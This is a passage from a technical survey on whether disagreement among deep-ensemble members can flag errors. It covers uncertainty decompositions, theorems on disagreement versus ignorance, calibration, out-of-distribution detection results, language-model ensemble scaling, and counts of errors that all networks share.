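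Researchers usually call the members' average uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a blurred photograph. They call the disagreement epistemic, meaning it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. This reading comes from Bayesian statistics. If the members were random draws from the posterior (the distribution over weights given the training data), their disagreement would estimate how much we would learn about the label by finding out the right weights.

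The members of a deep ensemble come from training with different seeds, not from sampling the posterior. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) cites evidence that splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts becomes unreliable when an ensemble is small or its members come from the wrong distribution. The equation still holds algebraically, but the two parts may not measure what their names suggest. The paper also describes an alternative that compares every pair of members using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another. Its average over all pairs is zero exactly when all members give the same output, so it cannot flag a shared error either.

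### What averaging gains

The same split works with squares in place of logarithms. Let

$$U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

which is 0 for a certain output and grows as the probabilities spread out. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, show that

$$U(\bar p) = V + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)$$

where *V* is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over all classes. (The variance measure in the earlier table covers one class only and divides by *M* − 1 instead of *M*.)

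*V* also has a meaning in terms of errors. The Brier score of an output compares it with the true label *y*:

$$B(p,y) = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A perfect output scores 0, and an output that puts all its probability on a wrong class scores 2. If labels occurred with the probabilities in *p*, the average Brier score would be $U(p)$.

Take one class and write each member's probability as the ensemble's average plus a deviation, $p_{m,k} = \bar p_k + \delta_{m,k}$. The deviations average to zero, so when we square $p_{m,k}-t_k$ and average over the members, the cross term disappears:

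$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,k}-t_k)^2 = (\bar p_k - t_k)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \delta_{m,k}^2$$

Adding up the classes gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m B(p_m,y) - B(\bar p,y) = V$$

The ensemble therefore beats its average member by exactly the variance. (The main text of Abe and colleagues' paper prints this with the sign reversed, which would make the ensemble worse than its average member. The derivation in their appendix has the right sign.)

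The true label appears on the left side of this equation but not on the right. For the sign in glare, *V* is 0.35. If the sign shows 30, the average member scores 1.72 and the ensemble 1.37. If it shows 80, the average member scores 0.70 and the ensemble 0.35. Averaging lowers the score by 0.35 in both cases, although the ensemble is badly wrong in the first and right in the second. The variance therefore measures how much averaging helped, not how much error remains.

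Now suppose that five members look at a sign that shows 30, and each gives the output (0.005, 0.99, 0.005), which is 99% confidence in 50. The average equals each member's output, so every measure of disagreement is zero. The members' own uncertainty is also tiny, with an entropy of 0.06 and $U(\bar p)$ of 0.02. The Brier score is 1.97, close to the worst possible. If the sign had shown 50, the score would have been 0.00015, but every quantity the system can compute at run time would have been the same.

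### Bias that all members share

For networks that predict a quantity, the same algebra gives the familiar split of the squared error into bias and variance. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average prediction over all possible seeds, $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance over seeds and $f^*(x)$ the true value. The expected squared error of one member is

$$E\big[(f_m(x)-f^*(x))^2\big] = \big(\mu(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

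and the expected squared error of the average of *M* members is

$$E\big[(\bar f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big] = \big(\mu(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{M}$$

More members shrink the variance term but not the squared bias. The spread of the members' predictions estimates only $\sigma^2$. Adding 10 to every prediction leaves the differences between members unchanged, so no measure of spread can detect a bias that the members share.

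For example, if the true pressure at a point is 110 and five members predict 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101, their sample variance is 0.5, while the squared error of their average is 100. The spread leaves out both this shared error and the scatter of real measurements around the true value. The intervals around predicted song release years also left out both, and they contained far fewer true values than they should have.

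An alarm based on spread can still work if inputs with a large bias also tend to have a large variance. That is plausible, since both may come from a shortage of training data, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

### When disagreement does not track ignorance

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives two theorems in which disagreement among the networks depends on how they were trained and can differ greatly from how much they have failed to learn.

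Both start from the question of what it means to lack knowledge, which Young makes precise with a small example. Inputs come from two regions, and a fair coin toss, hidden from the learner, sets a bit *J*. In region 0, labels are coin flips independent of *J*. In region 1, the label equals *J*. The learner trains only on data from region 0 and must predict a label in region 1. The learner is like a driver who has seen road signs only in their own country and meets a foreign sign with two equally plausible meanings.

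Data from region 0 carry no information about *J*, so the uncertainty about the label in region 1 stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the training set. A single label from region 1 removes all of it. Young concludes that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, depends on where the data come from. The point also holds when region 1 is rare. If one training input in a million came from there, a training set of 100,000 would probably contain none.

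The first theorem is easier to follow in a noisier version, where the label in region 1 matches *J* only 90% of the time. Someone who knew *J* would still have an uncertainty of 0.325 about the label, and someone who did not would have 0.693, so knowing *J* would reduce the learner's uncertainty by 0.368. An ensemble could represent this correctly if half of its members gave label 1 a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence would then also be 0.368.

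Training can remove this spread. Young's first theorem makes three assumptions:

- The networks are able to represent the best possible prediction, and that prediction alone minimises the expected loss.
- With enough training, every seed leads to that prediction.
- The disagreement measure is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members give the same output.

Since the learner cannot know *J*, the best prediction in region 1 is 50:50. Every member converges to that prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero, but the uncertainty about *J* is a property of the problem and remains at 0.368. In Young's experiment, the divergence among eight small networks fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

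Ordinary deep ensembles are far from meeting these assumptions. The loss favours 50:50 in region 1 only if the networks are trained on labels from region 1, as Young's were. Those networks learned from a stream of new tasks, each with its own hidden bit, similar to how people train networks to solve many small problems from context. When a deep ensemble is trained once on one dataset from region 0, its loss doesn't constrain its predictions in region 1.

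The theorem also does not produce a common-mode confident error, because each converged member gives a 50:50 answer and a confidence threshold would catch a confidence of only 0.5. It does show that low disagreement is not a reliable sign that the ensemble has learned what it needs.

The second theorem is closer to ordinary practice. It concerns the interpolation regime, in which a network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data exactly, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. Young proves it for a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs.

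A linear model with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the value 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 but never changes the second, because the second input is zero, so the second weight keeps its random starting value $w_2$. For a new input (1, 2), the model predicts $3 + 2w_2$. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the members' predictions is $4\alpha^2$. This variance is 0.04 when $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 4 when $\alpha$ = 1, although both ensembles learned only that the first weight is 3.

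In general, let $P_N x$ be the part of a new input *x* that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. Young shows that the variance across members is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f_m(x)\big) = \alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$$

This assumes noise-free training values, more weights than examples, and training by small gradient steps until the fit is exact. With 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9% for $\alpha$ from about 0.03 to 10.

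In the two-weight model, a small $\alpha$ produces a common-mode confident error. If the true second weight is 1, the right answer for the input (1, 2) is 5. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, nearly all members predict values between 2.6 and 3.4, so they agree closely on a wrong answer.

Young's reading of the result, that disagreement measures initialisation noise, is too strong when disagreement is used as an alarm. The factor $\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$ is zero when the training data settle the answer, and it grows as the input moves away from what the data cover. If the true weights are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the real uncertainty is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, and the disagreement is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ on every input. A constant factor does not change which inputs rank as most uncertain, and the builder can choose the threshold on labelled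 data. The theorem does count against using disagreement as an absolute measure of uncertainty, and against reusing a threshold for an ensemble with different training settings.

Real deep ensembles are non-linear and rarely train until the fit is exact, and Young places them somewhere between the two theorems. Builders often use weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training. In the linear model, weight decay would shrink what remains of each member's starting value, and so reduce the disagreement, without the model learning anything from the data.

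Heiss and colleagues make the same point about practical ensembles. Batch size, learning rate, weight decay and initialisation all affect how much members differ, but builders usually choose these settings without considering that effect. They correct for this by tuning two constants on labelled data. One adjusts the confidence of every member, and the other multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble's mean score. This reduced the ensembles' loss on text classification by up to 15%. But where all members agree, that distance is zero, so the second constant has no effect.

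### When disagreement equals the error rate

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues reach a far more favourable result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). If two networks each have an error rate ε, their disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs they label differently, can range from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that the disagreement rate is close to ε for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that this nearly holds even for networks that share a training set and differ only in their seeds.

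Researchers trained 100 networks in each of several ways on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. When the networks differed only in their starting weights, the error rate averaged 33.7% and the disagreement rate 30.7%. When they also had separate training data, the rates were 33.6% and 34.8%. Someone with unlabelled images could thus estimate a network's error rate by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree.

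Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error through calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs for which a share *q* of all possible seeds lead to a given label, that label is correct for a share *q*. They prove that a calibrated ensemble has equal disagreement and error rates, averaged over seeds. When calibration is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the calibration error.

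With two classes, there is a short proof that members of a calibrated ensemble disagree with each other as often as they err, on average. Suppose that, for each of 100 scans, 90% of the networks trained from different seeds predict "tumour". Two of these networks give different labels with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90 of the scans show a tumour, and a network errs on each of these with probability 0.1. It errs on each of the other ten with probability 0.9. The average error is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, the same as the disagreement. In general, if a fraction *q* of networks predict "tumour", both quantities are 2*q*(1 − *q*). They are equal for every *q*, so their averages over all inputs are equal too.

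On the ten scans without a tumour, the error rate is five times the disagreement rate. On the other 90, disagreement is higher than error, and the two differences cancel over the full batch. Disagreement is 0.18 on every scan, so an alarm based on it cannot separate the two groups. The theorem therefore supports estimating how many errors a batch contains, but not finding them.

The equality even puts a figure on how many errors a second network would miss. Let *s* be the share of inputs on which two networks give the same wrong label, and *w* the share on which they give different wrong labels. Counting the cases gives a disagreement rate of 2ε − 2*s* − *w*. If this equals ε, then

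$$s = \frac{\varepsilon - w}{2}$$

With two classes, *w* is zero, and a second network repeats exactly half of the first one's errors. Doran and Reif's digit readers fit the formula closely, making 45.5 errors on average and disagreeing on 46 images. Disagreement estimated the error rate almost exactly, but comparing the networks missed half of the one-bit network's errors.

### Where calibration fails

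In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue that the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. They show that the disagreement rate is the average of $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, where $\bar p_k$ is the share of seeds that lead to label *k*. This is the quantity *U* from the Brier score, so the disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's vote shares predict. Calibration means that such predictions are accurate, so the equality of disagreement and error follows almost at once. The disagreement rate measures total uncertainty and does not isolate the epistemic part.

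In practice, checking calibration on new data requires labeling some of it, and anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this objection in a caveat, though they suggest that one may be able to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using its test images and CINIC-10, which has the same classes but also includes images from another source. On both sets, calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The equality itself was more robust than the theory behind it. Test error still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two levelled off, which the calibration measures do not explain. Jiang and colleagues also found approximate equality under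 many changes of image style, but not, for instance, when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches.

When disagreement serves as an alarm, calibration matters most where there is no disagreement. If every seed gives the same label, *q* is 1, and a calibrated ensemble must always be right on those inputs. The theorem's condition thus excludes any input on which every seed gives the same wrong answer, for instance because the training data consistently mislabelled similar examples.

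Suppose that all members give the same wrong answer on a share *c* of inputs, and that the ensemble is calibrated on the rest, with error and disagreement rates both equal to ε. The overall error rate is then (1 − *c*)ε + *c*, but the overall disagreement rate is only (1 − *c*)ε, so disagreement underestimates error by exactly *c*. If ε is 5% and *c* is 1%, the error rate is 5.95% and the disagreement rate is 4.95%, and the gap cannot be detected without labels.

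A good overall calibration score does not rule out these errors either. When Doran and Reif's two networks agreed, their shared answer was wrong only 0.2% of the time. Few calibration checks would detect such a small deviation, although it halved the comparison's coverage.

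## Experiments on how differently separately trained networks predict

Networks that differ only by chance won't necessarily disagree much. The usual evidence that they do comes from 2019 experiments by Fort and colleagues, who asked why ensembles outperform Bayesian neural networks, even though the Bayesian approach has a stronger theoretical basis. They proposed that training runs from different starting weights find different solutions, while popular approximations to Bayesian training explore only the neighbourhood of one solution.

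### Different weights and different answers

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They first compared networks by treating each one's weights as a single long vector and measuring the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Networks trained from different starting weights had a similarity close to 0.

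That alone shows little, because two long random lists are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, and reordering a network's internal neurons, along with their connections, changes the list without changing any prediction. An alarm depends on distance in function space, where two networks are close if they predict alike. Measured by the share of inputs they labelled differently, snapshots from one training run were similar to each other, and networks from separate runs differed much more.

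The researchers also made variants of one trained network without retraining it, by moving its weights in random directions, switching off neurons at random, or drawing new weights from bell curves fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. The variants could have quite different weights, but they predicted much as the original did. The members of an ensemble built this way from a single training run should therefore disagree less than separately trained networks, so their disagreement would give less warning of errors.

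Differences in starting weights and in the order of the data both contribute to disagreement, but starting weights contribute more. On graphics processors, two runs with identical starting weights and identical batches still ended with different predictions, whereas on Google's TPU chips such runs always learned the same function.

Two networks can also disagree simply because one is less accurate. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues divided each network's disagreement with a reference network by the network's own error rate, and plotted the result against its accuracy. The lower limit on the plot is a curve for a copy of the reference network with some predicted labels changed at random. If the reference is right on 90% of images and the copy on 85%, about 5.6% of the labels have changed, which gives a height of 0.056/0.15, or about 0.38. The upper limit is a curve for a network whose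 errors are independent of the reference's. At 85% accuracy, that network would disagree with the reference on 23.3% of images, a height of 1.56.

Separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the variants, but they did not reach the upper curve. The gap between them and the variants was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

### What a disagreement rate can mean

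Suppose two networks sort images into ten classes and each is right 90% of the time. They can disagree on at most 20% of images, twice their error rate. If they err independently, exactly one is right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of images, and both are wrong on another 1%. If their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they choose different labels on eight-ninths of that 1%, so they disagree on about 18.9% of images in total.

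These rates can be converted into detection coverage. Comparing two networks misses only the share *s* of inputs on which they give the same wrong label, so the coverage is 1 − *s*/ε. With *w* again standing for the share on which they give different wrong labels, the earlier formula for the disagreement rate, *d* = 2ε − 2*s* − *w*, then gives

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d+w}{2\varepsilon}$$

For the two networks with 90% accuracy:

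| How they err | Disagreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same image | 20% | 100% |
| Independently, with wrong labels spread evenly | 18.9% | 98.9% |
| Half of each network's errors are identical, the rest separate | 10% | 50% |
| Always on the same images, always with different labels | 10% | 100% |
| Identically | 0% | 0% |

Two networks with a disagreement rate of 10% could catch half of the errors or all of them. Since *w* cannot be negative, the coverage of two equally accurate networks is at least half the height in the plot.

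Fort and colleagues show their rates only in plots, but Jiang and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10 networks. Networks that differed only in starting weights erred on 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%, where independent errors would have made them disagree on 54.8%. Their disagreement rate was 0.91 times their error rate, so comparing two of them would catch at least 46% of the errors. Doran and Reif's digit readers disagreed on 0.46% of images, compared with 0.91% for independent errors. Different seeds do produce different functions, but in both cases the networks disagreed only about half as often as independent errors would imply.

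### Disagreement on unfamiliar data

Members should disagree more on inputs unlike the training data, because the data constrain their predictions less there. Fort and colleagues tested this by showing photographs of house numbers to CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained only on images of animals and vehicles. Five separately trained networks disagreed much more than the alternatives, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.384, compared with 0.153 for snapshots from one run and 0.034 for the least varied of the sampling methods.

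In absolute terms, the average difference between the networks was small on images for which no available answer was right. The paper sums this divergence over the networks, so for five of them it corresponds to 0.077 on the scale used earlier. On that scale, the worn speed-limit sign scored 0.22 and the maximum for five networks is ln 5, or 1.61.

In 2022, Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks. They tested the ensembles on the original test images and on shifted images, including CINIC-10, new test sets collected by the original procedures, and images with artificial blur or fog. The variance between members' predictions was higher on the shifted images.

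But shifted data also contain more images about which each member is unsure. To separate the two effects, the researchers computed the variance and the members' average uncertainty (the quantity *U* from the Brier score) for each image. They then compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty. The difference in variance nearly disappeared, and in every case it was either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

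Disagreement therefore adds little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. In a separate test with exact Bayesian inference, the variance did stay higher on unfamiliar data after the same correction, which is another reason not to treat ensemble members as draws from a posterior.

This result is discouraging for using disagreement as an alarm, but not decisive, because the experiment tested whether disagreement identifies shifted images, not whether it identifies wrong answers. Among images with equal average uncertainty, members could still disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones. However, Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles are less well calibrated on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. If members agree as readily on shifted images as on familiar ones of equal uncertainty, but are wrong more often when they agree, a threshold chosen on familiar data will let more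 errors through.

### Disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, directly tested at a larger scale whether disagreement among ensemble members can flag unfamiliar inputs. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet. The familiar inputs were images from 200 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar ones came from nine collections, including plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, colonoscopy frames and random noise.

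The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. Energy is a score computed from a network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. The near-ImageNet images show classes similar to the familiar ones.

| Score | Average over the nine collections | Near-ImageNet images | iNaturalist |
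|---|---|---|---|
| One network's entropy | 86.0% | 78.2% | 89.6% |
| Disagreement (Jensen-Shannon) | 83.5% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Members' average entropy | 88.1% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Entropy of the averaged output | 88.2% | 79.7% | 91.1% |
| One network's energy | 88.6% | 76.0% | 90.8% |
| Members' average energy | 90.2% | 77.6% | 92.4% |

Disagreement among five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, with the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the error rate on the other group was 90% using disagreement and 59% using entropy.

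This is because members have to be confident to disagree strongly. On most of the unfamiliar images, each member spread its probability over many classes, as the five members did for the sign in fog, so their entropy was high but they had little room to disagree. Xia and Bouganis instead attribute the benefit of ensembles in this task to averaging. Each member makes its own mistakes in detecting unfamiliar images, and averaging the members' scores cancels some of them.

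Disagreement was the best of the scores only on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained ResNet gave confident answers to them. This collection comes closest to the errors that worry a safety engineer, because a check for low confidence is weak on it by design. It is still a favourable test for an ensemble, because one network's confident error may come from that network's peculiarities, and separately trained networks will often disagree about such an image. A collection of images that fooled many networks would be a harder test.

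Any label given to an unfamiliar image is wrong, so flagging the image catches an error. But the benchmark penalises alarms on all familiar images, including the 19% that the average member mislabelled. In a hazard analysis, alarms on those mislabelled images would be correct. The results are strong evidence against using disagreement alone to recognise unfamiliar images, but they provide little evidence about how well it catches errors on familiar ones.

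### Several small networks or one large one

A builder with the budget for five networks could train one larger network instead, and Abe and colleagues argue that this gives the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set.

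Some of that correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same baseline score. The researchers therefore ran controls and found that the improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles, or of two single models. The ensemble thus helped in much the same way, image by image, as a better single network.

Their other evidence is that ensembles gain no extra robustness on shifted data. Among single networks, accuracy on shifted data rises almost linearly with accuracy on the familiar test set. Ensembles lay on the same line, not above it as they would if disagreement brought extra robustness. So did ensembles that mixed different architectures, drawn from 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple way to improve accuracy, since training one network that matches an ensemble is not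 always easy.

Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that separate training runs can produce networks with different features, the patterns that a network's last hidden layer responds to. Training does not reward a feature that adds nothing to those already learned, so each run keeps only some of the possible features. Different selections can work equally well on the training task and very differently on a new one.

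To test this, they trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and joined their features together. They then trained a new linear classifier on the joined features for each new task. The accuracies were:

| Source of the features | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 23.5 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
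| Four networks trained jointly as one | 94 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten networks trained separately | 235 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The jointly and separately trained versions have the same architecture, so comparing them shows the effect of the training method. In the jointly trained versions, one component network contributed nearly all of the performance, and the components' accuracies differed by up to 73 percentage points.

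The ten small networks and the wide one are equally accurate on ImageNet, so the ensemble did not win merely by being the better model, and the comparison meets the standard that Abe and colleagues set. The two studies differ mainly in the final layer. Abe and colleagues kept every network's final layer and the same classes, while Zhang and Bottou trained a new final layer on labelled examples of the new task. Both results can hold if the members have learned different things that their own final layers hardly use. An alarm compares final outputs, so it gets no benefit from those hidden differences.

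In one experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another, using no labels from the new hospital in training. Accuracy rose from 66.6% for one network to 76.5% with the joined features of twenty, although they did not compare this with a larger single network. The accuracy of single networks had a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs, and two networks whose accuracies differ by ten points must disagree on at least a tenth of the images. In this experiment, disagreement between seeds would therefore have given some warning that the new hospital was different.

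Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), compared ten ResNet-18 networks with a single network four times as wide, which had more parameters than all ten together. When a new linear classifier was trained on their features to classify CIFAR-100, the ten networks reached 29.8% accuracy and the wide network 25.1%. Yunis reports that Yang, Zhang and Bottou showed in 2025 that the larger network also does worse when both use the same amount of computation.

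Yunis then compared an ensemble of six small language models with a single model three times as wide. All were trained on simple stories and tested on articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, which required no new final layer. The ensemble did slightly worse than the wide model on stories but better on the articles, which is harder to reconcile with the straight line that Abe and colleagues found for images. However, the models were very weak, so the ranking may not hold for competent ones. The ensemble's loss on the articles was 7.68, which in natural logarithms is the loss from guessing among about 2,000 equally likely words.

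Separately trained networks can also all learn the same features. Yunis describes a test that Shah and colleagues devised in 2020, in which each training picture joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to find the label. The digit is easier to learn, and neither larger networks nor ensembles used the photograph at all. When Yunis swapped the digits in the test pictures but kept the labels, an ordinarily trained network got nearly all of them wrong. An ensemble of such networks would agree on the wrong answer almost every time.

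### Measurements on pretrained language models

Most of the image experiments are from 2019 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement between pretrained language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Some pairs of models differed only in seed, while others, such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of similar size, also differed in training. The study used web pages collected in August 2026 to avoid text that the models had already seen.

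Their measure, the spread, is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. They combine members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, and with this choice the spread on any one text depends only on the predictions, not on the word that actually follows. A member's avoidable loss, the part that a perfect predictor would not have, then splits into two:

$$\text{member's avoidable loss} = \text{spread} + \text{ensemble's avoidable loss}$$

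Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the first part visible and the second invisible. A false statement to which every member assigns the same probability adds nothing to the spread, so all the error it causes is in the invisible part.

Both parts shrink as models grow, approximately as powers of the number of parameters. In one family of models trained on web text, the exponent is −0.162 for the spread and −0.240 for the invisible part, so making the models ten times larger reduces the spread by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. Disagreement between models therefore accounts for a growing share of their error. The size of that share depends on the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows. The researchers estimate this loss at 0.317 per byte of text and repeat their fits for values between 0.26 and 0.33.

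Several of their other findings are relevant to building an alarm. Members that share their early training and branch off later disagree much less than members trained separately from the start, which agrees with what Fort and colleagues saw in small image networks. The spread was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. More training data made little difference past a certain point, at least for the small character-level models on which they could test this.

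All of these are averages over many words, so a high average spread does not show that the members disagree on the particular sentence that is false. Finding that out would require checking individual answers and counting how many of the wrong ones the members share.

Whether several models predict text better than one larger model depends on whether training data or computation is limited. With fixed training data and unlimited computation, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that loss would approach 3.34 as more models of 300 million parameters are added, and 3.43 as a single model is made larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect ensembles to become more competitive as models grow. In the simulations of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening a single model worked better on small budgets and adding members worked better on large ones. But at large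 budgets, a single model sixteen times wider than the original width limit had a lower loss than ensembles of up to 32 members at that limit. These comparisons measure total loss, which, like accuracy, is weak evidence of how many errors disagreement between members would catch.

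## Experiments that count the errors all networks share

Several groups have counted the inputs that every network in a set gets wrong. They worked mostly with photographs and mainly wanted to learn how similar networks are, rather than how well they would work as an alarm.

### Overlap beyond chance

Two networks that are each right 90% of the time will be right together on most images even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that removes this automatic overlap. It ignores which label a network chose and records only whether the label was right. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong. Independent networks with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would reach

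$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

by chance. Error consistency, an application of the statistic known as Cohen's kappa, is the overlap beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 for independent networks and 1 for networks that err on exactly the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues left the Pearson correlation out of their comparison because they considered it unsuitable for measuring agreement. For two networks with the same error rate, though, the two measures are identical. If each errs with probability *p* and both err on a share *J* of images, then $c_{\text{obs}} = 1-2(p-J)$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 1-2p(1-p)$. Substituting these gives

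$$\kappa = \frac{J-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

which is the error correlation $\rho$. When the error rates differ, a positive $\kappa$ is somewhat smaller than $\rho$.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with one another and with people. They used ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On all three kinds of altered image, the networks' errors overlapped more than people's did, with an average $\kappa$ between 0.48 and 0.67. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. The researchers concluded that such networks may be less useful in an ensemble than builders would like.

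That value is uncertain because it is the largest among 120 pairs and, with only 160 line drawings, has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated such margins for a later experiment that compared 52 networks with people, and found them too wide to tell which networks err most like people. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the overlap among the networks' own errors.

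In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suspected that years of reusing the same ImageNet test images had not led to overfitting because the models were so similar. Among 66 published models, two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the 50,000 images, where independent errors would have given 62%, for a $\kappa$ of about 0.6. The average model erred on 24.4% of images, so a second model was also wrong on roughly 69% of the images the first got wrong.

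More accurate networks did not share noticeably fewer of their errors. Mania and colleagues also compared twenty CIFAR-10 networks found by an automated architecture search. Their mean accuracy was 96.8%, and pairs were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images. $\kappa$ is therefore again about 0.6, and a second network repeats about 61% of the first one's errors.

### Images that every network gets wrong

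All 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the images, which the pairwise figures alone would not have predicted. In one calculation, Mania and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that some images are so easy that every model gets them right, and that the models err independently on the rest. Fitting this to an error rate of 24.4% and an overlap of 85% makes 35% of images hard, with each model wrong on 69% of those. All 66 models would then be wrong on about one image in 100 billion. The researchers acknowledged that real models do not err independently on the harder images.

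Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, ran a more controlled version of the count. They started from the standard recipe for training ResNet-18 on ImageNet and varied one thing at a time: the starting weights, data order, optimiser, batch size, learning rate or number of passes through the data. They also trained on half the data, trained two networks on separate halves, replaced ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121, and combined several changes. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 71%, and $\kappa$ was about 0.7 whatever they varied. Changing the architecture changed the errors no more than letting the graphics processor round its sums in a different order.

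Thirteen of these networks were all correct on 48.2% of the 50,000 images and all wrong on 14.3%, or about 7,150 images. If all images had been equally difficult and the networks had erred independently, they would all have been correct on 0.8% of the images and all wrong on none.

Gottschalk and colleagues give a comparable figure for five small convolutional networks trained separately to sort handwritten letters into 26 classes. About 4% of test images were misclassified by all five networks.

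| Networks | Average error rate | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed | Share of the average network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks, letters | 9% | 0.0006% | 4% | about 45% |
| 13 networks, ImageNet | 31% | 0.00002% | 14.3% | 46% |
| 66 models, ImageNet | 24.4% | practically 0 | 4.7% | 19% |

The last column gives the largest share of errors that an alarm comparing all the networks' labels could miss. The real share is probably lower, because networks that are all wrong may still choose different labels, especially with a thousand to choose from. For the thirteen networks, the alarm would catch at least 54% of the average network's errors.

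It would also give many false alarms. The labels differed on at least the 37.5% of images where one or more networks were right and one or more were wrong. On 20.9% of all images, the average network was right but some other network contradicted it, so the alarm would go off on 30% of its correct answers. Raising the threshold, for example to three dissenters, would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through.

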